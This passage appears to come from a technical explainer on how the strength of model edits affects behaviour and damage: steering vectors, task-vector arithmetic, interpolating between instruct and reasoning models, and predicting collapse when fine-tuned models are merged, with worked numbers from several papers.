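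| α | glad | joyful | tired | gloomy | Both joyful words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 1.0% | 55.0% | 40.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.2% | 1.8% | 55.6% | 36.4% | 8.0% |
| 0.5 | 25.5% | 14.2% | 42.3% | 18.0% | 39.7% |
| 1 | 40.0% | 50.0% | 8.0% | 2.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 13.8% | 86.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | almost 100% |
| 3 | 3.1% | 96.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | almost 100% |

At α = 1, the model assigns exactly the same probabilities in the sad context as in a joyful one. Above 1, the edit pushes the model beyond anything in its training data.

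### Most words rise and then fall

"Glad" belongs to the target concept, yet its probability peaks at about 41% near α = 0.9 and then declines, because "joyful" has a higher log-odds and takes probability from it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that nearly every word's probability has a single peak as α increases. The exceptions are the words with the highest log-odds, whose probabilities keep rising, and the words with the lowest, whose probabilities keep falling. A word's probability rises as long as its M is above the average M of the words that are currently most likely, and increasing α keeps raising that average.

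The probability of a word outside the target concept always peaks at a lower strength than that of a word inside it. "Tired" peaks near α = 0.1. An off-target word can also peak at a negative strength, so that its probability falls as soon as the strength rises above zero. There is therefore a range of strengths in which the target words become more likely and several of them remain plausible choices. At higher strengths, the word with the highest log-odds has nearly all the probability, which may help explain why strongly steered models repeat themselves.

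The total probability of the target concept behaves better than that of its individual words. Call this total F. Its rate of increase is

dF/dα = F(1 − F) · (average M inside the concept − average M outside it)

The averages use the steered probabilities, and the gap between them is always positive for the target concept, so F never falls. The factor F(1 − F) is small when F is near 0 or 1 and largest when F is one half, so the curve is S-shaped. The early gain is linear only over a short range. For a concept that starts out very rare, the curve looks flat at first and then steepens. The edit already raises cross-entropy during the flat part, so a test at low strength can show that increase with no visible benefit.

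Raising the probability of the target concept lowers the combined probability of all the others. As the edit strength α grows without limit, the probability of every off-target concept goes to zero, though some rise for a while first. According to the paper's discussion of its theorem, one group of these concepts returns to its unsteered probability, but the theorem and its proof both give a limit of zero.

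### Cross-entropy rises with the square of the strength

For small α, the increase in cross-entropy on the training data is

ΔCE(α) ≈ (α²/2) · Σⱼ πⱼ Varⱼ(M)

where πⱼ is the share of the training data that has context j, and Varⱼ(M) is the variance of the log-odds among the words that might follow that context. This has the same form as the cost of a weight edit at a minimum, with the variance playing the role of the curvature.

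The slope of the cross-entropy equals the average M that the steered model predicts minus the average M in the data. For a perfectly trained model, these averages are equal at α = 0, so the slope there is zero and the cross-entropy has no linear term in α.

The variance appears because only differences in M between words matter. If every word had the same M, steering would multiply all the probabilities by the same factor, and the rescaling would cancel it. A steering vector therefore causes a larger increase when M varies widely among plausible next words. In the sad context above, the variance is 1.47, so the predicted increase is about 0.74α². At α = 0.1, the predicted increase is 0.0074 and the exact increase is 0.0084. At α = 0.2, the exact increase is 0.038, which is 4.6 times as much, so the fourfold rule is already only approximate.

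At high strengths, cross-entropy rises without limit in the simplified model, eventually in a straight line, but it levels off in a real transformer because of normalization. The transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each layer reads it and again before computing the output scores. The later layers can therefore add only a limited amount, R, however large α is. The final stream is h + αv + R, and when α is large enough, αv is much larger than the other two terms. For example, adding a perpendicular vector ten times as long as the stream leaves the sum within six degrees of v.

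Once that happens, the output scores approach fixed values that depend only on v, so the model gives the same next-token probabilities for every prompt. Cross-entropy then stops rising because the prompt has no influence left for more steering to remove.

### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on 11 models, from a one-layer model with 9 million weights to Qwen3 8B, and on 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying and math. For each concept, they built a vector from 500 texts that expressed it and 500 that did not, and added the vector at every position of the prompt.

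The prediction about cross-entropy was the best supported. In every model, cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around a steering strength of α = 0 and flat at large strengths. This shape appeared even though the web text was a substitute for the real training data, which was unavailable for most of the models. MMLU accuracy also fell as steering toward "evil" became stronger.

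The probabilities of individual words also clearly rose and fell when the researchers steered middle and late layers. At α = 200, the most likely next tokens under steering toward joy included "happiness" and "laughter". The plots follow only the eight tokens that were most likely at that strength, so they show little about the rest of the vocabulary. The tokens that became most likely were the ones with the most extreme log-odds when the researchers steered the final layer, which the simplified model describes more closely, but generally not when they steered intermediate layers.

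To test the predicted S-shaped rise of the target concept, the researchers had each steered model write 32 completions for each of 12 prompts, and a larger model judged whether the concept was present. They report that the prediction was "more often true than false". The curves were erratic when they steered early layers, less consistent in Llama 2, and less clean for hard concepts such as lying than for easy ones such as joy. In some cases, a dash or a period became the most likely token and the output degenerated.

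Some curves rose, dipped and rose again. In the case examined, steering a small Gemma model toward "evil", this happened because the judge counted weakly related words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. Giving the judge stricter instructions removed most of the early rise. The original instructions also had the judge accept any related word even if the text made no sense, so these curves do not show whether the output was usable.

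In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) measured similar curves but also tracked whether the output stayed coherent. He steered six models to refuse requests or to stop refusing them, both in ordinary chat and as agents that use tools. A standard logistic (S-shaped) curve fit best in only one of five cases. When OLMo-2-7B worked as an agent, the measured effect was 0.995 at a strength of 30 but about zero at 43, by which point its output had collapsed. The target behavior can therefore disappear at high strength, which cannot happen in the simplified model.

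Pinto also found that the same strength can have different effects in different settings. In Qwen2.5-7B, the edit that induces refusals reached half its effect at a strength of 33.0 in chat but 20.6 when the model worked as an agent. In Llama-3.1-8B, the strength needed was instead higher for the agent, at 5.9 compared with 4.8 in chat. The theory allows for such differences because the position of the curve depends on how likely the concept already was in that context. Someone who chooses a strength in chat may therefore apply a much stronger or weaker edit than intended when the model works as an agent.

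### Does steering always hurt?

Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that "steering necessarily degrades global performance". This is correct within their simplified model, because a model whose probabilities match the data exactly already has the lowest possible cross-entropy on that data, so any change to those probabilities must raise it. Their theorem isn't needed for this conclusion, but it shows how fast cross-entropy begins to rise.

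The conclusion does not hold for every text or test. On a new text, the slope of the cross-entropy at α = 0 is the average M that the model predicts minus the average M in the text. If the text uses the target words more often than the model predicts, the slope is negative and a little steering lowers the cross-entropy. In the four-word example, suppose the sad contexts in a new collection continue with "glad" 12% of the time, "joyful" 3%, "tired" 50% and "gloomy" 35%. The model underestimates the probability of the joyful words, so its cross-entropy on this collection is lowest when α is about 0.22.

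The theorem applies even less directly to benchmark accuracy. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that steering Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, improved its accuracy on both GSM8K and a set of commonsense questions across a broad range of strengths. Accuracy rose with the steering strength α at first and began to decline at about 0.5. This is good evidence that steering doesn't always reduce accuracy, but the edit was meant to improve reasoning, so it is weak evidence that an edit for cheerfulness or refusal would help with math. Strengthening an edit unrelated to the test could raise or lower accuracy, and there is no particular reason to expect it to help.

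If the curvature is positive, even an edit that helps at low strength does harm when made strong enough, because the squared term eventually outgrows the linear one. In the quadratic approximation, the benefit falls to zero at exactly twice the best strength, and any stronger edit leaves the model worse than before the edit.

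## Scaling a single weight edit up and down

In 2022, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced task vectors in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* and used one to make a language model less toxic. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on highly toxic online comments, then subtracted the resulting change in weights (the task vector) from the original model. Given a provocative opening line, the original model wrote toxic text 4.8% of the time and the fine-tuned model 57%. After the subtraction, the rate was 0.8%.

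The edit also raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 16.4 to 16.9. This increase looks small because the researchers had effectively set it in advance. They tried coefficients from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and reported the largest one that kept perplexity within 0.5 points of the original. The result therefore shows how much toxicity the edit removes when perplexity is allowed to rise by half a point. A stricter limit would have meant a smaller coefficient and probably more toxic text.

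In GPT-2 Small, the same procedure lowered toxicity only from 3.7% to 2.5% and raised perplexity by just 0.1. The search probably stopped there because it tried no coefficient above 1, so a stronger edit might have removed more toxicity without exceeding the perplexity limit.

### A floor on the control task

For image classifiers, Ilharco and colleagues set a minimum accuracy instead. They wanted a model to forget one task, such as telling car models apart, while keeping its accuracy on a control task, the general image recognition test ImageNet. They tried coefficients from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and chose the highest one at which the model kept at least 95% of its original ImageNet accuracy.

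The next table gives the results for their largest model, averaged over eight tasks. "Gradient ascent" means training the model to get the unwanted task wrong.

| Edit | Accuracy on the task to forget | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 75.5% |
| Subtracting the task vector | 19.0% | 72.9% |
| Random vector of the same length | 60.9% | 72.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9% | 16.3% |

The task vector and the random vector both lowered the ImageNet score by 2.6 points, but the task vector lowered the score on the unwanted task by 45.8 points and the random vector by only 3.9. Because the capability loss was the same for both, this is strong evidence that the direction of the edit matters.

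The gradient ascent result is less informative because it shows that edit only at full strength, where it looks useless. Moving the original model only part of the way toward the gradient ascent model gave better combinations of forgetting and ImageNet accuracy than subtracting task vectors did.

The 95% rule is still used. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025), for example, reports its subtraction results under it. The rule is simple and makes papers easier to compare, but the 95% threshold is a convention. It allows a model that scores 90% on the control task to lose 4.5 points and a model that scores 40% to lose only 2. The rule also protects only what the control task measures. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that subtracting too strongly can damage general capabilities and may affect demographic groups differently.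 An average score on one control task could miss both problems.

Subtracting a task vector also works poorly when the model already shows the behavior strongly before fine-tuning. Ilharco and colleagues found that subtraction removed more accuracy on tasks that fine-tuning had improved more. If fine-tuning barely changes the behavior, the task vector gives no clear direction to move away from.

Adding a single task vector from an unrelated task can improve a model's performance slightly. In one experiment, researchers took T5 language models already fine-tuned on four text classification tasks and searched 427 models from a public library for a task vector to add. They used held-out data to choose the vector and its coefficient. The average score rose from 78.1 to 78.6.

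### Scoring the behavior and the damage separately

A floor shows only one point on the trade-off. Xu and colleagues, whose formula for weight edits and steering vectors appears earlier, measured behavior and damage at many strengths. They wanted to score each without the other affecting the result. For example, a judge may find no cheerfulness in gibberish from a heavily edited model, even though the edit has made the model favor cheerful words.

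Their method uses pairs of answers to the same request. Suppose the request is for a short restaurant review, and the two answers are "The food was excellent" (positive) and "The food was terrible" (negative). Let P₊ and P₋ be the probabilities that the model assigns to them. Preference and utility are then

preference = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility = log(U / (1 − U)), where U = P₊ + P₋

Both are log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The definitions assume that each answer's probability is the product of two independent parts, the chance of writing a valid answer and the chance of choosing that side. Dividing P₊ by P₋ cancels the first part, and adding them recovers it.

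Here is the pair with invented probabilities at three strengths:

| Edit | "Excellent" | "Terrible" | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 8% | −1.39 | −2.20 |
| Moderate | 6% | 1.5% | 1.39 | −2.51 |
| Strong | 0.98% | 0.02% | 3.89 | −4.60 |

The strong edit makes "excellent" 49 times as likely as "terrible", but the model now gives 99% of its probability to other text. That text could be incoherent, like "food food wonderful", or it could be a good review worded differently. The score is the same in both cases because it counts only the two listed answers. If an edit moves probability from "The food was terrible" to "I loved every dish", utility falls even though the model still writes coherently.

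Utility also differs from capability as measured by math or knowledge scores. Xu and colleagues compute the probability of each answer one token at a time, always supplying the correct preceding tokens, so one mistake cannot cause the next. The same was true of the older fact-editing tests that *The Mirage of Model Editing* criticized. A smaller problem is that, for answers of different lengths, Xu and colleagues allow averaging the log-probability per token, and the resulting numbers are no longer probabilities of whole answers. Their sum can exceed 1, in which case utility is undefined.

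### What the sweeps found

Xu and colleagues ran the experiments on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B and presented them at the ACL conference in July 2026. In each model they edited a single layer by changing one weight matrix directly ("local weights"), adding a LoRA to the same matrix, or adding a steering vector to the residual stream. The behaviors were psychopathic answers to a personality test, power-seeking answers to open questions, and ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering. They trained each kind of edit with ordinary fine-tuning and with RePS, which trains the edit to favor one response in a pair. For steering vectors they also tried the plain difference of averages.

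The curves had similar shapes in all three forms. Preference rose nearly linearly while the strength m was small, then bent and flattened out. Utility peaked near m = 0, stayed close to its maximum over a narrow range, and then declined in both directions until it leveled off. A slight edit sometimes raised utility a little, which fits the earlier point that an unedited model need not be optimal for every kind of text.

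In the simplified steering model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the log-odds between two words change exactly linearly with steering strength, so the bend in the preference curve must come from something their model leaves out.

### The validity-decay formula

Xu and colleagues explain the bend with a hypothesis about activations. During training, they argue, the activations from ordinary text concentrate in a limited region, or manifold, and the later layers learn to interpret activations from that region. A small edit leaves the activations near it. A large one pushes them away, and the later layers no longer process them reliably. They call the degree to which the later layers still work validity and model it as

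D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)² / s)^(−p)

D is 1 when validity is complete and falls toward 0 as the edit's strength moves away from m₀, the strength at which the edited activations cross the manifold. A larger s makes the decline start later, and a larger p makes it steeper. Positive and negative strengths each have their own m₀, s and p because models often respond differently in the two directions.

The two curves are then

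preference(m) = (am + c) · D(m) + b

utility(m) = k · D(m) + d

Here a measures how well the edit aligns with the behavior, and b, c, d and k are constants. The edit affects preference directly, through the term am, but affects utility only through lost validity. This assumes that the edit's direction is roughly perpendicular to whatever direction in the activations represents competence.

When m is small, D is close to 1 and preference follows the straight line am + c + b. What happens at large m depends on p. For m₀ = 0, s = 100, a = 1 and the other constants zero, the predicted preference is:

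| m | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 8.4 | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 16.9 | 9.5 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 31.5 | 10.0 | 1.0 |

The curve levels off at a new height only when p is one half. If p is smaller, the curve keeps rising, and if p is larger, it peaks and then returns to where it started. The researchers fit p to the data, so the formula can describe any of these shapes.

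### Does a good fit support the explanation?

The curves fit the data very closely. An R² of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means a fit no better than a flat line at the average. In most settings, R² was above 0.95 for both preference and utility. The lowest value was 0.83, for a LoRA on the psychopathy data.

A close fit is weak evidence for the manifold, though, because the formula is flexible. The preference curve has nine adjustable numbers (a, b, c and two sets of m₀, s and p), and the utility curve has eight. Requiring the two halves to meet at m = 0 removes one from each. Many smooth formulas with that many adjustable numbers would fit a line that bends and flattens.

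A harder test is to fit the curve on one set of examples and use it, unchanged, to predict another. Xu and colleagues did this as well. On the psychopathy and power-seeking data, the predictions of preference were good, with R² above 0.8 in 25 of 28 cases. These are the values for AxBench:

| Edit | Trained by | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local weights | Fine-tuning | −4.25 | −12.03 |
| Local weights | RePS | −1.16 | −3.82 |
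| LoRA | Fine-tuning | −0.56 | −0.40 |
| LoRA | RePS | 0.74 | −0.13 |
| Steering vector | Difference of averages | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Steering vector | Fine-tuning | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Steering vector | RePS | 0.65 | 0.74 |

A negative R² means the curve predicts worse than a flat line. An R² of −12.03 means the curve's squared error is about 13 times that of the flat line. When the researchers refitted the curve to the same held-out examples, R² rose to 0.99. So the formula could describe those examples almost perfectly after being fitted to them, but it couldn't predict them beforehand.

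They conclude that the curves mostly generalize well, with occasional failures for edits that depend on the input. This is fair for steering vectors but too generous for local weights on AxBench, where all four predictions of preference failed. The held-out set had only eight examples per concept, which adds noise, but steering vectors were tested on the same examples and did much better. A more likely reason is that a weight edit changes the output by an amount that depends on the input, so a curve measured by sweeping the edit's strength on one set of prompts can't be relied on to hold for another.

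Normalization could also explain the shape of the curves. It makes cross-entropy level off in a strongly steered transformer, and it would flatten both curves even without a manifold. Both explanations could be partly right, and two tests that the published fits don't include could separate them. The first is to measure how far edited activations lie from ordinary ones and check whether that distance predicts the drop in utility. The second is to check whether a single D fits both curves, since the same loss of validity is supposed to cause both.

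### Training the edit to do less damage

The same analysis led Xu and colleagues to a training method, SPLIT, which doesn't depend on the manifold being real. It trains the edit to minimize

loss = w₁L₊ + w₂L₋ + g · max(0, t − (L₋ − L₊))

where L₊ = −log P₊ and L₋ = −log P₋ are the losses on the two answers. The first two terms protect utility by keeping both answers likely, including the one that the edit is supposed to discourage. The last term increases preference, since L₋ − L₊ is exactly the preference log-odds. It applies only while preference is below the target t. With t = 3, for example, the penalty disappears once the positive answer is about 20 times as likely as the negative one.

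The terms have opposing effects on the negative answer. When L₋ is below the target, its total weight is w₂ − g, so training makes the negative answer less likely if g is larger than w₂. Above the target, only w₂ remains, so training makes the answer more likely again. The target therefore acts as a stopping point, which ordinary fine-tuning on positive answers lacks.

A language model gave each AxBench output three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The table shows the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is low if any one is low.

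| Model and edit | Fine-tuning | RePS | SPLIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, local weights | 1.45 | 1.64 | 1.62 |
| Gemma, LoRA | 1.52 | 1.65 | 1.64 |
| Gemma, steering vector | 1.45 | 1.56 | 1.65 |
| Qwen, local weights | 1.13 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| Qwen, LoRA | 1.32 | 1.40 | 1.64 |
| Qwen, steering vector | 1.58 | 1.64 | 1.65 |

SPLIT clearly beat fine-tuning in every case except Qwen's steering vector, where the gap was small. Its advantage over RePS was large in one case and modest in another. In the other four, the two methods were within 0.02 of each other, a difference too small to mean much with 80 test prompts. SPLIT still had the highest rating for the concept alone in all six cases. These tests show that the edited models still write well and follow instructions, but they don't measure whether the models kept their math ability or factual knowledge.

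### Mixing an instruct model with a reasoning model

Xu and colleagues edited one layer. A much larger edit separates two versions of Qwen3 that its developer released side by side. The instruct version answers directly, and the thinking version first writes out a long chain of reasoning. Several groups have mixed the two:

θ = (1 − λ)θ_instruct + λθ_thinking

This is the same as adding λ times the difference between the thinking and instruct models' weights to the instruct model. It shows how far one can scale an edit between two trained endpoints without breaking the model, though the edit isn't purely behavioral, since the thinking model is also better at hard math.

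Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Thinking Spectrum*, expected problems because the weights of the two models in each pair were far apart. The length of the difference was 7.9% of the length of the instruct model's weights for the 4-billion-parameter pair and 3.8% for the 30-billion-parameter pair, compared with about 0.6% for two pairs of models that others had merged successfully. However, no mixture collapsed, and scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, stayed mostly the same across the mixtures. Creative writing scores dropped at some values of λ, which Lan and colleagues attribute mainly to muddled formatting, such as stray reasoning tags.

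A second experiment shows how much this depends on direction. Lan and colleagues randomly deleted half of the entries in the difference and doubled the rest, which destroyed nearly all language ability. Other fine-tuned models tolerate this procedure even when 99% of the entries are deleted and the rest are scaled up correspondingly more. Each entry d becomes either 0 or 2d, which is the same as adding or subtracting d at random, so the procedure adds a random vector exactly as long as the edit. The models could be moved the same distance toward each other without this damage.

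Answer length and accuracy on competition math changed slowly up to about λ = 0.6 and then jumped. Lan and colleagues tested λ from 0.6 to 0.7 in steps of 0.01, running each setting 20 times. In the larger pair, most of the gain on AIME 2024, a math competition, came between 0.60 and 0.63. On the harder AIME 2025 it came between 0.61 and 0.65, and on the still harder HMMT 2025 it began only around 0.69. A coefficient chosen on easy problems can therefore be slightly too low for hard ones.

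Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, mixed the same 4B pair but describe the path as smooth. They also mixed Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reasoning model trained from it by DeepSeek. These are their averages over five math tests, with token use as a share of what the thinking model needs:

| λ | Qwen3-4B: accuracy | Tokens | Answers that use thinking | 7B pair: accuracy | Tokens | Answers that use thinking |
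|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% | 38% | 0% | 34.6% | – | 0% |
| 0.3 | 81.0% | 36% | 0% | 52.0% | 21% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 85.3% | 53% | 64% | 57.6% | 52% | 18% |
| 0.7 | 89.9% | 73% | 100% | 66.2% | 69% | 79% |
| 1 | 88.2% | 100% | 100% | 67.3% | 100% | 100% |

The two descriptions can both hold, because an average can rise smoothly while individual answers switch abruptly from one mode to the other. In the 4B pair, no answers used thinking at 0.3, about two thirds did at 0.5 and all did at 0.7. Accuracy also doesn't always rise along the path. In the 7B pair, it fell on AIME 2024 from 23.3% at 0.3 to 20.0% at 0.5.

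Consistent with these results, *OckBench* (2025) swept the 4B pair and chose 0.6 as the point where stable reasoning begins. Measures of style tend to change more gradually. *MI-Distillation* (2026) compared reasoning texts from mixed models numerically and found them similar at neighboring coefficients but not at distant ones. *The CoT Encyclopedia* (2025) mixed a model trained on multiple-choice questions with one trained on open questions. Most features of the mixed model's reasoning shifted smoothly as the proportions changed, though on one benchmark several crossed over near an equal mix.

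At λ = 0.7, the 4B mixture was slightly more accurate than the thinking model and used 27% fewer tokens. Lan and colleagues also found mixtures that beat the thinking model on both accuracy and token use, at 0.8 for the small pair and 0.7 for the large one. They suggest that a mixture resembles a checkpoint from partway through training, before the model learned to write needlessly long answers. This is plausible and matches the earlier result that keeping 60% of a long training run's weight change can beat keeping all of it. However, they acknowledge that the developer didn't train the thinking model from the instruct model. Averaging an aligned model back toward its base uses the same arithmetic for a different purpose.

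Yang and colleagues also trained a small model to pick λ for each question instead of using one value for all of them. This raised the 4B pair's accuracy to 91.6% at 71% of the tokens, which is 1.7 points higher than a fixed λ of 0.7 achieved with almost the same number of tokens.

### Going past the endpoints

All of these mixtures lie between two trained models. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (May 2026) went outside that range, using a method much like the one for toxic GPT-2. They trained a model to show more of an unwanted behavior and then moved the weights in the opposite direction.

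Zheng and colleagues trained models on programming problems by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a reward reinforces successful attempts, starting every run from the same model. The unwanted behavior was writing programs that work on small inputs but are too slow for large ones. The loosest reward required a program to pass only the tests with inputs under 100 characters, and the strictest required it to pass every test.

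On hard problems, stricter rewards mostly changed how the models failed. When the 32-billion-parameter model was trained on tests with inputs under 1,000 characters, 17.3% of its attempts were too slow and 37.5% were wrong. When it was trained on all tests, 8.7% were too slow and 49.0% were wrong. The share of problems solved stayed about the same. Some slow programs also contain hidden bugs, so the researchers reran the slow programs with 100 times the time limit and had a language model examine the rest. This reclassified between 5% and 32% of the slow programs as wrong, but the trade-off between slow and wrong programs remained.

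They then moved along the line between a loose and a strict model:

θ = (1 − α)θ_loose + αθ_strict

At α = 0 the edited model is the loose model, and at α = 1 it is the strict one. Values between 0 and 1 reproduced the trade-off that otherwise required a series of training runs, and values outside that range extended it. Above 1, fewer programs were too slow and more were wrong than in any trained model. Below 0, the opposite happened. In the 32B model with access to a Python tool, the share of problems solved stayed nearly flat from α = −0.5 to 1.5. Outside that range, the share fell, mainly because the model ran out of tokens before finishing and left no readable program.

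At α = 2, the model's correct programs also ran faster than the strict model's. On the 141 medium and hard problems that both models solved, they were 1.14 times as fast (95% interval 1.04 to 1.27). On problems where the strict model's program took over a second, they were 1.30 times as fast.

The models solve different problems as α changes, even though the solve rate stays flat. They solved 24.4% of the hard problems at every α in the sweep, 47.2% at only some values, and 28.5% at none. Of the problems solved by at least one of the models at the two extremes, α = −2 and 3, only a little over half were solved by both. The edit exchanged some abilities for others, which the total does not show. To take advantage of this, Zheng and colleagues pooled models from different points on the line. A pool drawn from between the endpoints solved up to 79 of the 123 hard problems, and adding models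 from beyond them raised this to 88.

### Why the smaller model broke sooner

In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the stable range was narrower, and most failures below α = −1 were unreadable or unfinished outputs. The experiments don't isolate the cause of the narrower range. However, the same 7B models broke down sooner on hard problems than on medium ones, and the size of the edit can't explain that difference because the weights were identical. Harder problems probably lead to longer attempts, in which errors have more room to build up and the model is more likely to reach the token limit. Problems that are hard for the 32B model are even harder for the 7B model, so the same mechanism could explain at least part of the gap between them.

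The unit of α may also matter, because an α of −1 means one full gap between the loose and strict models, and this gap may be a larger share of the weights in one model than in another. The smaller and larger models also differ in developer and in their training before the reinforcement learning.

The direction matters at least as much. Zheng and colleagues trained two more 7B models, one to solve a problem on the first try and one to solve it at least once in eight tries. Mixing them again gave a smooth trade-off. But at α = −0.5 and 1.5, where the 32B programming models had been stable, performance fell both on the first try and over 100 tries. The safe range for one edit therefore doesn't reliably predict the safe range for another, even when both use the same formula.

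A smaller edit may produce the same behavior. The weight difference in the 32B model was spread almost evenly over its 64 layers, but exchanging only the middle 32 layers between the loose and strict models reproduced the full shift in behavior. Exchanging the first and last 16 had almost no effect. Scaling only the middle layers would leave out about half of the edit's squared length. Whether this would also widen the stable range is an open question.

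### Edits that accumulate

Many small edits, each at a normal strength, can also add up to move a model far from its starting point. This happens when someone corrects facts in the model's weights one after another.

Suppose each edit to a weight matrix is 1% as long as the matrix itself, treating both as vectors. As with merged task vectors, 1,000 perpendicular edits add up to about 32% of the matrix's length, while 1,000 edits in the same direction add up to ten times its length. If curvature is equal in every direction, then under the quadratic approximation the perpendicular edits raise the loss 1,000 times as much as a single edit does, and the aligned edits raise it a million times as much. The approximation would fail long before that point, but it shows why edits that repeatedly push in a similar direction are more dangerous.

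The norm of an edited matrix can understate how much the matrix has changed. If the total change is perpendicular to the original matrix and 32% as large, the matrix's norm grows by only 5%, since √(1 + 0.32²) is about 1.05. The distance from the original weights shows the full 32% change. Capability tests should also compare the edited model with the original. If each edit lowers the score by a tenth of a point and the tester compares the model only with its previous version, every edit will seem harmless, although 100 of them would lower the score by 10 points.

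## Merging several edits: interference and collapse

A merge of several fine-tuned models can perform far worse than their shared base model, even when each of them works well alone. In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and two specialists, one trained further from it on math and the other on code. They averaged the two task vectors and added half of that average to the base model. On an average of six tests (GSM8K and five multiple-choice tests), the base model scored 68.0, the math specialist 61.5, the code specialist 64.8 and the merged model 49.5. The merged model's accuracy on GSM8K was about 23%, compared with more than 80% for the base model and for each specialist.

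One paper calls a merge destructive if the merged model's average score falls more than 10 points below the base model's or its perplexity exceeds 100. The usual explanation for such a collapse is interference, meaning that the task vectors change the same weights in conflicting ways.

### How two task vectors can disagree

Suppose training on math raised a certain weight by 0.004 and training on code lowered it by 0.002. Averaging the two changes gives +0.001. This cancellation leaves the merged model with only a quarter of the math change and reverses the code change. If math training instead raised the weight by 0.006 and code training left it alone, the average is +0.003, so the math change is halved even though no opposing change cancelled it. A one-sided change like this may hold knowledge that only the math model has.

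Lee and colleagues measure both kinds of disagreement with one number. If K models change a weight by τ₁, τ₂, …, τ_K, the interference at that weight is the variance of the changes:

I = (τ₁² + … + τ_K²)/K − ((τ₁ + … + τ_K)/K)²

The first term is the total power of the changes, and the second is the power that remains after averaging, which they call signal power. Interference (I) is the part that averaging removes. In the cancellation example, total power is 10 × 10⁻⁶ and signal power is 1 × 10⁻⁶, so I = 9 × 10⁻⁶. In the one-sided example, the two powers are 18 × 10⁻⁶ and 9 × 10⁻⁶, so I is again 9 × 10⁻⁶.

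The results match because, for two models, I is a quarter of the squared difference between their changes, and that difference is 0.006 in both pairs. Changes of +0.013 and +0.007 would give the same I, even though both are positive. If two models' changes are identical, I is zero, however large the change.

To separate the two kinds of disagreement, Lee and colleagues calculate how much of the interference comes from opposite signs. For two models, this amount is the square of the smaller of the two opposing changes. It is 4 × 10⁻⁶ in the first example, or 44% of the interference, and zero in the second. Over whole models, opposite signs accounted for 0.3% to 72% of the interference in their merges.

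### Earlier remedies: TIES and DARE

The best-known remedies remove part of each task vector before averaging. *TIES-Merging* (2023) introduced a method that targets small changes and sign conflicts. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) describes its steps:

1. Set the smallest changes in each task vector to zero.
2. Add up the remaining changes at each weight and take the sign of the total.
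3. Average only the changes that have this sign, multiply the result by λ and add it to the base model.

For changes of +0.004 and −0.002, the total is positive, so TIES discards the −0.002 and uses +0.004. A plain average would give +0.001.

DARE, from *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023), deletes a random share p of the entries in each task vector and divides the rest by 1 − p, which keeps each entry's expected value the same. In the paper's experiments, the model's internal representations kept a cosine similarity above 0.95 to those of the fine-tuned model after DARE deleted 90% of the entries. Lan and colleagues' random deletion was the same procedure with p = 0.5.

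However, the division also lengthens the task vector. Its squared length grows by a factor of 1/(1 − p) on average, so deleting 90% of the entries makes the vector about 3.2 times as long. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the math and code task vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.26. If the two vectors are equally long, the DARE merge should be about 2.85 times as long as the plain average, which is the ratio Lee and colleagues measured. The DARE merge scored 30.0, far below the plain average's 49.5.

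Neither TIES nor DARE reliably prevents losses from merging. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, fine-tuned eight base models on eight language-understanding tasks and merged the eight specialists from each base. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, plain averaging lost 17.3% of the specialists' accuracy, TIES lost 21.8% and DARE lost 57.0%. TIES beat plain averaging in only three of the eight base models, each time by less than one percentage point, and DARE was worse than plain averaging in all eight. These losses are measured against the specialists, so a merged model can show a large loss and still be no worse than the base model.

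### A score that needs only the weights

Lee and colleagues treat interference as noise. In their model, each specialist's change to a weight is a useful part that all the specialists share, plus a random part with variance v. Averaging K models divides the variance of the random part by K, and multiplying the average by a coefficient c multiplies its standard deviation by c. The merge therefore adds noise with standard deviation c√(v/K). Since v is unknown, they substitute the measured interference, averaged over the merged weights:

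score = c · √(I/K)

The calculation needs no test data, and computing the interference for a 7B model takes about two minutes on an ordinary processor. Because c multiplies the average of the K task vectors, each one enters the merge with a strength of c/K. Their default is c = 1/K, so in a merge of two models each task vector has a strength of one quarter. A model can contribute even less than a quarter of its original task vector, because they first shorten the longer task vectors to the length of the shortest. They merge only the feed-forward part of each layer and keep the base model's weights for everything else, including attention.

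If every weight had changes of +0.004 and −0.002, √(I/2) would be about 2.12 × 10⁻³. The score would be 1.06 × 10⁻³ at c = 0.5 and 2.12 × 10⁻³ at c = 1. Lee and colleagues put the threshold for collapse at 1.9 × 10⁻³, so they would predict that this merge is harmless at c = 0.5 and destructive at c = 1.

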